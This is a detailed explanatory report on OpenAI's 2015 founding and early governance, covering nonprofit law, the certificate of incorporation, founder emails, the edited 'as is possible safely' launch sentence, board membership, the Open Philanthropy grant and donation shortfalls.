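# The Founding and Early Governance of OpenAI: Its Mission, Its Safety and Openness Commitments, and Whether They Were Kept

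## Background: nonprofits, AGI and the kinds of evidence

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, a corporation with no owners and a stated public purpose, and its founders said it would develop AI for the benefit of humanity without needing to make money. Investors have since put tens of billions of dollars into a business under the nonprofit. Former employees, law professors, two state attorneys general and a federal court have all examined whether OpenAI kept its early commitments. They often disagree because they consider different commitments or rely on different documents.

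Four of the founders appear throughout this report. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator when OpenAI was founded, co-chaired the nonprofit and later became OpenAI's chief executive. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was the other co-chair, donated about $38 million and left the board in February 2018. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, is OpenAI's president. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024.

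### What a tax-exempt nonprofit is

A nonprofit corporation is formed under state law, which for OpenAI is Delaware's, and its federal tax exemption is separate. OpenAI is exempt as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. According to the IRS, the federal tax agency, such an organisation must operate exclusively for exempt purposes such as education or science, and none of its earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual. It may still pay salaries, even high ones, if they are reasonable for the work. If an influential insider takes more than a fair price, the IRS can tax both that person and the managers who agreed to it.

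The exemption also depends on the founding documents, which, under the IRS's *Organizational test*, must limit the organisation's purposes and permanently dedicate its assets to an exempt purpose. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, directors who no longer want to run a charity may dissolve it, but they cannot take back its assets and must pass them to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes. Much of the legal argument about OpenAI starts from these rules. The directors cannot vote to turn the charity's money, or software its staff wrote with that money, into private property. They can sell the charity's assets at a fair price, but the proceeds are charitable assets too.

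Changing a charity's purpose is harder still. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit-law specialist at UCLA, explains that a charity needs a court's approval to redirect assets already devoted to its purpose, and that the attorney general takes part in the case. The court applies a doctrine called *cy pres* (old French for "as near as possible"). It allows a change only if the original purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new use must stay close to the old one. A board can change the charity's activities much more freely, so it matters a good deal whether a restructuring alters the activities or the purpose.

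Shareholders can sue the directors of an ordinary company, but a charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too many or too vaguely defined to go to court. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", whom the state's attorney general represents. In most states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2021), only the attorney general has standing to sue over misused charitable funds or directors who enrich themselves. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both supervise OpenAI, because it incorporated in Delaware and works and holds assets in California. *California Government Code Section 12598* gives California's attorney general "primary responsibility" for protecting charitable assets in the state. An attorney general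 can typically seek remedies against directors, dissolve the charity, or, as NAAG notes, settle in return for reforms and monitoring.

Private citizens have few ways to enforce a charity's obligations in court. An attorney general may let a private person sue on the state's behalf as a "relator", but California refused Musk that role in April 2025. California courts also hear people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust. In a January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor could have such an interest, which let Musk's charitable trust claim go forward. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, warned that depleted budgets would make it hard for state and federal regulators to act effectively. An attorney general's inaction is therefore not a finding that a charity did nothing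 wrong.

Directors owe a charity two main fiduciary duties. The California Department of Justice's guide describes the duty of care as acting as an ordinarily prudent person would in the same position, which includes asking questions and not simply following management. The duty of loyalty is to put the charity's interests ahead of one's own. The guide covers California corporations, while OpenAI's directors answer to Delaware law, which uses the same names for these duties. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed during its restructuring, lists the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries as those to whom the nonprofit's board owes these duties. The list does not include investors, so a director of the nonprofit who gives up profit for the mission is doing the job properly.

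A charity can still own a business. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to California's attorney general, cites the Mozilla Foundation, a charity whose for-profit subsidiary develops Firefox and has signed commercial deals with Google and Yahoo. Such a subsidiary can take outside investment and pay its investors, but the charity must keep control of it, use that control for the charitable purpose, and get fair value for anything it hands over.

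A nonprofit's formal control over a subsidiary can be hard to exercise in practice. In Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025), UCLA law professor Jill Horwitz asked how a nonprofit's purpose would continue to govern a subsidiary if the nonprofit did little more than appoint its directors. Axios noted that the business pays those directors and that they have a financial reason to maximise its profits, regardless of who appointed them.

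The term "public benefit corporation" means different things in Delaware and California. OpenAI's business is now a Delaware public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. California uses the term for its ordinary charities, which may not distribute profits to anyone.

### AGI, safety and openness

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in April 2018, defines it in more economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition does not specify what share of work counts as "most", whether manual labour is included, or who decides whether a system qualifies. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure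 Works and Why Changing It Matters* relays a report that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, used a different test in their contract, based on whether a product generates $100 billion in profits.

The term AGI has also been applied retroactively to OpenAI's original mission. OpenAI's lawyers told California that the founders adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But the 2015 purpose clause, quoted by Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, refers to "technology related to artificial intelligence" and does not mention AGI. The two are compatible but are different undertakings, so readers should check the date of any wording presented as the original mission.

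"AI safety" covers at least two kinds of worry. One is that a very capable system might act against human interests in ways people could not reverse. Sutskever had this in mind in a September 2017 call when he suggested a mission to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, and a "friendly" AGI is one whose goals are good for people. The other worry is that products already in use might give dangerous advice, help criminals or harm young users. The California Attorney General obtained undertakings on both, including continued measures to reduce risks to teenagers and a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release. A company could do well on one and badly on the other, so anyone claiming that OpenAI kept or broke its "safety" promises needs to say which kind they mean.

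"Open" is even more ambiguous, because a research group can release papers, code or weights. A paper explains a method and its results, but other people must rebuild the system themselves. Code is the program that trains or runs a model, and outsiders who have it may still lack the data and computing power to reproduce what the group built. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Releasing weights is therefore the most useful option for outsiders, but also the hardest to reconcile with concerns about misuse.

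A company can withhold all of these and still let the public use its model through a website, though someone who expected published weights would not accept that as openness. Sutskever's idea of openness was close to this kind of access as early as 2016. In an email that Fortune (2024) quoted, he told Musk that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup." Nine years later, OpenAI's lawyers gave "freely available intelligence" as proof that the company was delivering on its mission, citing more than 500 million users of ChatGPT.

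### Three kinds of commitment

Chan Loui argues that a charity's legal purpose is a binding commitment, rather than a goal one sets for oneself or a promise between friends. OpenAI's founders and managers also made commitments outside that legal purpose, and both critics and defenders tend to conflate the two.

*Legal duties* come from the certificate of incorporation, the conditions of tax exemption and state law. Directors break them by diverting charitable assets, enriching themselves at the charity's expense, or running the organisation for some other purpose. Disappointing the public is not in itself a breach. The duties also depend on the wording, and OpenAI's was loose in places. The 2015 clause committed the corporation to "seek to open source technology for the public when applicable", and "seek" and "when applicable" leave the directors wide discretion. Someone alleging a breach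 would probably have to show that the directors withheld technology for reasons unconnected with the charity's purpose, and a single unreleased model would be weak evidence of that.

*Published pledges* are what OpenAI announced in its launch statement, the Charter and many later posts. Generally, nobody can sue a company just because it abandoned a principle on its website. The fair test is to compare the exact words with what the company did, and to check whether it admitted changing course. The Charter's line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", quoted in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), sounds legal, but a web page does not create a fiduciary duty. The directors' duties come from nonprofit law and would exist if OpenAI had never written the Charter.

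A voluntary pledge can become an obligation, though, and OpenAI's Charter gained some legal footing seven years after its publication. In October 2025 the Delaware Department of Justice obtained a commitment that OpenAI's new for-profit company would use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. California's agreement requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use.

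*Private assurances* are what the founders told one another. Breaking one may be shabby, but it is not necessarily unlawful. Under the California law that Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied in *Musk v. Altman*, a broken promise amounts to fraud only if the person who made it never meant to keep it and intended the listener to rely on it. The listener must also have relied on it reasonably and suffered a loss, and must sue within three years of when they discovered the deception or should have. Someone who sincerely promises to keep a nonprofit structure and changes their mind a year later has not committed fraud. A dispute over a private assurance therefore becomes a dispute about what the person intended when they made it, which is very hard to prove without that person's own notes.

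A decision can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a charity's decision to set up a for-profit subsidiary could be lawful and consistent with everything the charity had published, but still go against what one founder had told another.

### Where the evidence comes from

OpenAI's launch statement and blog posts, public from the start, are good evidence of what it promised. Because they also served to attract staff and donors, they are weak evidence of what its founders privately intended. The tax filings are public because federal law requires charities to disclose them. OpenAI's 2016 application for exemption, which Lévesque cites, gives its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Officers sign such forms under penalty of perjury, though they are also trying to obtain an exemption.

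The founders' emails were released in stages. Musk first sued in February 2024 (Heath, 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*), and in March OpenAI published a few emails that suited its defence, including the "Yup" exchange. Musk brought a new case in federal court that August, and many more emails became public as exhibits. OpenAI responded in December with a timeline and further documents. The emails are probably genuine and were written at the time of the events, but a litigant selected each batch.

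Brockman's private journal is the most revealing source and the easiest to misuse. Musk's lawyers obtained it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (Swift, 2026) reported that passages became public in January 2026. For example, Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". *The truth Elon left out* (OpenAI, 2026) printed longer notes of the September 2017 call, in which Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and a B-corp or C-corp, both for-profit forms. The fuller text changes the meaning considerably, in OpenAI's favour. But OpenAI also made cuts, and even its longer extracts from the journal include Brockman's prediction that Musk's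 "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him".

The judge's order of January 2026 gathers much of this material in one place, but it also needs careful reading. OpenAI had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and a judge considering such a request must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side. Her account of the facts also quotes the same short phrase about a "philanthropic endeavor" without the words around it.

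Witnesses who testify under oath can be punished for lying and can be cross-examined, but the testimony in this case came about nine years after the events, from people with a great deal at stake. At the trial in May 2026, Brockman said that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). He also disclosed a stake in the company worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*). Musk had started a direct competitor, xAI, in 2023 and stood to gain if the court weakened OpenAI.

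Other critics have interests too. Sutskever, who voted to remove Altman in 2023, left to found the AI company Safe Superintelligence, and several former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. These interests are a reason to check the critics' claims against documents, but not to dismiss them. For example, former employees filed a court brief supporting Musk, and OpenAI's own lawyers approvingly quoted its praise of the nonprofit structure.

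Official papers can rest on one party's word even when they look neutral. The California Attorney General stated in the 2025 agreement that his office was "expressly and solely relying upon" information and representations from OpenAI. The agreement is therefore strong evidence of what OpenAI agreed to do, but much weaker evidence that what OpenAI said about itself was accurate.

Journalists' reports matter most where no documents have surfaced, as with parts of the 2023 board crisis, though these reports often rely on unnamed insiders. They also help readers check the parties' accounts of public events. For example, OpenAI says on its web page about Musk that a jury found against him "after carefully weighing all the evidence over a number of weeks". Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors deliberated for two hours, found that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had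 violated its nonprofit structure.

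## The founding in 2015

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit and the researchers would still get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

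Altman's proposal depends on the assumption that AI could not be stopped, but he gave no argument for it. If somebody is bound to build AGI, it helps to have a careful builder do it first, but if governments or companies could have held it back, a new and well-funded laboratory mostly pushes existing ones to move faster. Altman did not think regulation was hopeless, though. He wrote that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", and in June he was still planning to release a public letter about regulation once the laboratory was running.

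### Google, DeepMind and Larry Page

Google was the obvious company to worry about. It employed Sutskever and had bought DeepMind, a secretive London AI company, in 2014. Musk had quarrelled with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Years later he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because of late-night conversations at Page's house, after which he thought Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. The New York Times has described a party at which Page predicted that humans would merge with intelligent machines and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring people. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, dates the argument to 2013, though accounts of the date differ.

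Musk told Carlson this long after leaving OpenAI, and his account credits him with starting a project that Altman proposed in the emails. But he did worry about DeepMind at the time. In February 2016 he wrote to his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" rose every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and said they feared it too.

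In *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015), the founding researcher Andrej Karpathy recalled that Brockman left Stripe with an AI research start-up in mind and asked around the field for names. Altman was meanwhile setting up YC Research, Y Combinator's umbrella for research laboratories. Karpathy favored a nonprofit because of incentives. If AI might one day become dangerous, he did not want a large for-profit company to have a huge lead or a monopoly. But he called a nonprofit gatekeeper only a "lesser evil" and "still bad".

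### Who would control the technology

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", and safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant in unclear cases: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would have "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, so Altman did not assume, even in the first detailed plan, that everything would be public.

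The project was meant to spread power, but this plan gave a great deal of it to five people, and Altman proposed no way for anyone else to overrule them. He included two protections against self-interest. Researchers would get equity in Y Combinator, so their financial gain would not depend on what they built. And whoever ran the laboratory "probably shouldn't be on the governance board", according to The Verge's guide to the trial exhibits. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

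By 20 November the plan had changed. In an exchange that OpenAI published in 2024, Altman described a Delaware nonprofit, provisionally called YC AI, with himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board. Those three would hold most of the seats and elect two outsiders to the rest by majority vote. Sutskever would both direct the research and help oversee it, which weakened the separation Altman had suggested in June.

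Under the November plan, the bylaws (a corporation's internal rules) would also require the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

Musk's reply did not mention it. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, and he objected that YC stock on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives", although he had agreed to that arrangement in June. He thought it "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". The C corp's staff could own shares in their employer, but their wealth would then depend on the commercial value of what they built, which Altman's June plan was designed to avoid.

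OpenAI published this email as part of its case that Musk had wanted a for-profit. It is good evidence that he had no fixed objection to one in 2015, but it is a single tentative sentence in which Musk did not explain whether the nonprofit would control the company. Three weeks later, he co-chaired the launch of a nonprofit with no accompanying company. He did get a separate corporation, although some staff were unclear about this. Days after the launch, Karpathy told Fan that OpenAI "is, or will become" one of YC Research's laboratories.

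### Whether OpenAI adopted the safety bylaw

The public record does not show that OpenAI ever adopted Altman's rule, and several documents suggest that it did not. In the earliest, the Karpathy interview, Fan asked what OpenAI would do if it found an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. "We'd have to talk about it," Karpathy answered. If his contract had referred to a board-consent rule, he would presumably have mentioned it.

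Six months after the launch, OpenAI (2016) wrote that it was still "working to solidify our organization's governance structure". On an undated mission page, from when it had a full-time staff of 60, OpenAI wrote that it expected "to create formal processes" for keeping technology private when there were safety concerns. If its bylaws had already required the board's consent, it would have had such a process.

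OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which California's attorney general received that August, includes the bylaws. Their table of contents has no heading for the release of technology, and the provisions on membership and on the board's powers and election contain no rule about it. This is not quite proof, because such a rule could appear under another heading, or the founders could have put it only in the contracts.

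The rule would mainly have bound the staff, by stopping a manager or researcher from releasing something dangerous without asking. The directors could have repealed it whenever they liked, because under these bylaws they were the corporation's only members, and only members could amend the bylaws. They also had ultimate authority over everything the corporation did. The rule's value would also have depended on who was on the board, and the two outsiders had not joined by 2017 either. The form lists three directors: Altman, Musk and OpenAI's president, Christopher Clark.

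### Drafting the announcement

Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the launch post on 22 November. He wanted OpenAI to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He added that this was probably the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk liked the draft but wanted it to appeal more to the general public, with a longer, more technical version for recruits. The published post named no competitor, although Altman's first stated reason for the project had been to beat Google.

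The Verge describes an October email in which Altman suggested that Musk start with a commitment of $100 million and asked about another $30 million. In November Musk argued for announcing a much larger figure, $1 billion, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

The parties now describe that offer in ways that suit them. OpenAI (2025), in its counterclaims against Musk, alleged that he "pledged $1 billion in donations". His written offer was closer to a guarantee that he would cover whatever part of the sum other donors did not give, which could have been nearly all of it. The launch post attributed the $1 billion to the funders collectively and mentioned no guarantee. The funders ultimately gave far less, but readers could not have told from OpenAI's early spending whether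 the money existed, because the post said OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years".

On 8 December, the day OpenAI's certificate of incorporation was filed in Delaware, Musk rewrote the opening paragraphs of its press release. He told Altman that the press would quote them and that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". His draft committed OpenAI to spreading AI "as broadly as possible" and to ensuring that its power was "not overly concentrated". An hour later, Altman sent back a shorter version in which AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Both men warned recruits that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer".

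By 11 December the warning about concentration and the line about pay had gone from the opening, and recruits would now read in the post that "the work is difficult". That morning Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's salary by $100,000 to $200,000. According to an email from Brockman two months later, OpenAI first offered the founding team $175,000 each and added $100,000 the day after the launch. In return it asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Sutskever gave his word about an hour and a half before the announcement was due. That afternoon Musk wrote to the new team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

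The finished post presented OpenAI as a nonprofit research company that would develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", with no need to earn money for investors. It would try to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". The founders wanted there to be a leading institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest" when human-level AI came within reach. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish, would share any patents with the world, and would collaborate freely with other institutions. From the start, it also expected to work with companies "to research and deploy new technologies".

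The founders phrased much of this as hope or intention. They were "hoping to grow OpenAI into such an institution" and believed "the goal and the structure are right", but did not promise to keep that structure. They did not explain how the board would work or who could remove it. They also announced no safety research, despite warning how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Karpathy told Fan the following week that "we're not currently actively working on AI safety" and that much of the planned research looked conventional.

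### "As is possible safely"

One sentence of the post survives in two versions. As of June 2026, OpenAI (2015) states on its website a belief that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In 2015, many readers saw a version that ended "as is possible safely". Only the wording with "safely" makes safety a limit on how widely AI should spread.

OpenAI's launch post contained the word "safely" from the start. Popular Science's *New 'OpenAI' Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* quoted the sentence containing it moments after the post appeared. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the full text that day, including the word, as did a copy on Patrick Durusau's blog stamped 11:55 that night (*Introducing OpenAI*, 2015). The news agency AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) still included the word on 12 December.

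OpenAI probably removed the word within three days. bit-tech's *Tech giants form non-profit OpenAI group* (2015), published on the morning of 14 December, quoted the passage at length without it. bit-tech might have cut the word itself, since it also changed OpenAI's "expect to only spend" to "expect to spend only". But Bushell-Embling (2015), in *Tech leaders found $1bn OpenAI organisation*, quoted the same shorter wording a day later, and OpenAI uses that wording now.

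Two other quotations fit this dating less well. Future Timeline (2015) still included "safely" on 16 December, but this matters little, since a writer can work from an older copy or from someone else's article. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) is harder to explain because it has the launch date but lacks the word. However, its quotation joins pieces of two paragraphs, so it is a poor guide to the exact text. All of this dating relies on other people's copies, and a snapshot of OpenAI's own page from that week could still correct it.

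Nobody has explained the edit. Neither of the drafts from 8 December included "safely", so someone added the word in the last three days before the launch, and someone removed it almost immediately. The removal may have been stylistic, since "as is possible safely" is clumsy. OpenAI also continued to talk about safety. By June 2016, it was describing its mission as building safe AI and making sure that AI's benefits were "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". At launch, the commitment had been to distribute AI itself, whereas a company can share the benefits of AI while keeping the technology to itself.

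### How people received the launch

The launch post was the top story of the day on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, with 1,107 points and 376 comments (*HN Time Capsule*, 2025). The merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont got 200 points. Much of the press coverage repeated the announcement, sometimes in stronger terms than OpenAI had used. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, wrote that "any advances will be made publicly available" and referred to "the $1 billion donated". OpenAI had promised only to encourage publication, and the money had been committed but not yet donated, so some of what people later accused OpenAI of abandoning was never in its own text.

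Higginbotham welcomed the project but asked why everyone involved came from the technology industry. She wanted it to include people from Washington, and activists who thought that algorithms already treated their communities unfairly. The founders meant the organisation to act for all of humanity, so her objection was fair, and their governance plans did not address it. Altman's November plan included two outsiders, but the insiders would have chosen them.

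Others doubted that there was much to fear. A Fortune (2015) columnist was not frightened of intelligent machines because people have historically ended up harnessing technology. The reporter for MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* had spent the week in Montreal at NIPS, the field's main technical conference. Many researchers there had begun to think about long-term consequences, and the conference included a symposium on ethics. But most of the papers were about improving machine-learning methods, and the reporter thought that even "toddler-like levels of intelligence" would need much more.

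The most serious criticism came from people who feared advanced AI. Musk and Altman had defended their plan in a launch-day interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, parts of which The Kurzweil Library reprinted. Musk thought the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Levy asked whether that would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and collectively contain those who are not, and that many AIs would likewise work to stop the occasional bad actor. He worried more about a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

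The blogger Scott Alexander attacked this reasoning within the week, in an essay that the Future of Life Institute reposted as *Should AI Be Open*. He imagined well-meaning elites who stop any one country from monopolising atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building one. Both hemispheres are destroyed within a week. Altman's answer works if defenders can keep up with attackers and no AI gets far ahead of the rest, but not if one reckless user can do irreversible harm before anyone else reacts. Alexander quoted the launch sentence without "safely", the one word in it that conceded part of his point.

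On 2 January 2016 an acquaintance sent Musk the essay and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied with the email about not sharing the science. He accurately summarised the objection that, if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He did not dispute this. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

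## Legal purpose, board and donations, 2015 to 2018

Delaware received OpenAI's certificate of incorporation on 8 December 2015, three days before the launch post appeared. The certificate is the only document the founders wrote that month that has legal force. It is much plainer than the post and does not contain the words "humanity", "safety" or "AGI".

### The certificate of incorporation

Under Article Third of the certificate, OpenAI's specific purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of "technology related to artificial intelligence". The article limits the corporation to AI and to purposes the tax code recognises as charitable or educational. The wording is broad enough to suit a foundation that pays other people to do research as well as it suits a laboratory, and the bylaws include an article on making grants. In 2016, however, OpenAI made no grants and hired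 its own researchers.

Article Third also contains two promises, one firmer than the other. The first is that the technology "will benefit the public", with no qualifier, so directors who built AI purely for their own or investors' advantage would be acting outside the corporation's purpose. The second is that OpenAI will "seek to open source technology" for the public's benefit "when applicable". The certificate does not define "applicable" or specify who decides. Judge Gonzalez Rogers left out "when applicable" when she quoted this clause in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which makes the commitment look firmer than it was.

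The ban on private gain is much stricter. The corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person", and Article Fifth ties its property "irrevocably" to the purposes in Article Third. None of its income or assets may ever benefit a director, officer, member or any other private person. If OpenAI dissolved, any assets left after paying its debts would have to go to another tax-exempt organisation or to a government for a public purpose, though the recipient would not have to work on AI.

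Under Article Fourth, lobbying also may not be a substantial part of the corporation's activities. Altman had told Musk that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", but this clause limited how much it could lobby for it.

Critics read these clauses as limits on the corporation's powers. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which campaigners sent to the two attorneys general in 2025, argued that a restructuring contrary to the certificate would be *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's legal powers. Amending the certificate would not by itself let OpenAI redirect the assets it already held, because that requires a court's approval.

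### What OpenAI told the IRS

OpenAI filed Form 1023 on 1 September 2016 to apply for tax exemption. It told the IRS that it had no plans to help develop "commercial products or equipment" or to enter joint ventures with for-profit companies. Its research plans included an AI agent that could play many different games, a robot for housework, and technology that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language. OpenAI later gave a copy of the form to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

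OpenAI's statements about openness went further than the certificate. It called regular sharing of its research "central to the mission" and wrote, without the certificate's qualifier "when applicable", that it would release results on its website and share software under open-source licences. OpenAI also intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. It could do both, since the owner of software can license it to everyone and still own it. The charity would therefore own the software, which would fall under Article Fifth.

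Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the AP that the application looked typical, and that a charity must report changes to its structure on its annual tax returns, as OpenAI did. The form is good evidence of what OpenAI intended in 2016, or at least of what it was willing to tell the IRS. But because it stated plans rather than promises, it only weakly constrained what OpenAI did later. To show that OpenAI misled the IRS, a critic would need evidence that it already had commercial plans in September 2016.

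The IRS granted OpenAI's tax exemption on 3 November 2016, backdated it to the day of incorporation, and classed OpenAI as a public charity. That status is for organisations with support from a broad range of sources, and OpenAI did not yet have such support.

### Who sat on the board

The bylaws took effect on 4 January 2016 and allowed between one and seven directors. The directors were the corporation's only members. They elected one another every year and could remove a colleague without giving a reason. Under the certificate, however, the corporation has no members. The contradiction made little practical difference, because either way nobody outside the board, including staff, donors and the public, had a say in who governed OpenAI.

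ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which compiles data from OpenAI's tax returns, lists three directors for 2016: Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark, the chief operating officer. The list may be incomplete, because the AP counted four founding directors in the exemption application and OpenAI reported five voting directors on its 2016 return. For 2017 the list also includes Brockman and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

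Musk resigned from the board in February 2018, and Clark lost the title of director that year. Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, joined the board, as did Sue Yoon and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The returns list Sutskever as "research director", which could be a job or a board seat. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, another compilation of tax data, shows that OpenAI reported eight voting directors for 2018, six of them independent. Those numbers are consistent with this membership if OpenAI counted Musk, who had left, and if Brockman and Sutskever were the two employees on the board.

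Karnofsky is the first board member listed in the tax returns who was clearly an outsider of the kind Altman's November 2015 plan had called for. He joined the board in connection with a $30 million grant.

### The Open Philanthropy grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) announced the grant that March, giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend as it saw fit. Open Philanthropy's main backer was Dustin Moskovitz, one of the five people Altman had wanted as governors in June 2015. OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and for analysis of future policy problems.

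Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the money. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and it wanted influence there before that happened. The director who was to help oversee safety came from Open Philanthropy, which had disagreed with the launch post's case for openness. It had written that spreading AI widely might reduce the risks, but that institutions might also need to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 it thought OpenAI had moved towards the view that some breakthroughs might need to be kept secure, and it was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements".

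Open Philanthropy disclosed considerable conflicts of interest on the same page. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy said it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading organisations based largely on its technical advisers' views. It did not specify which advisers, and it also consulted other AI laboratories and safety groups. Still, two OpenAI employees may have helped make the case for the grant, and Karnofsky then had to oversee his housemates' safety work.

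The blogger Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money meant little to OpenAI and that the real benefit was endorsement as a safety project. This was a natural guess, since OpenAI supposedly had $1 billion behind it, but the tax returns suggest that the money mattered. One $10 million instalment equalled 30% of everything OpenAI received in 2017. In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter recalled Altman's attitude as a relaxed invitation to join in and doubted that anyone could clearly establish what difference one director had made.

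### $1 billion pledged, $133 million received

Charities report their income to the IRS every year on Form 990. In ProPublica's data from these forms, contributions to OpenAI add up to $133.2 million from 2016 to 2021, or 13.3% of the $1 billion that the launch post announced.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
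| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $30.8 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | $21.3 million |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $1.4 million | $19.9 million |

The figures after 2018 are harder to interpret because in 2019 OpenAI moved its staff and most of its work into a company that could take investment, and then needed donations much less. But the shortfall already existed by the end of 2018, when donors had given $96.9 million, OpenAI had spent $91.5 million, and it had almost no reserves.

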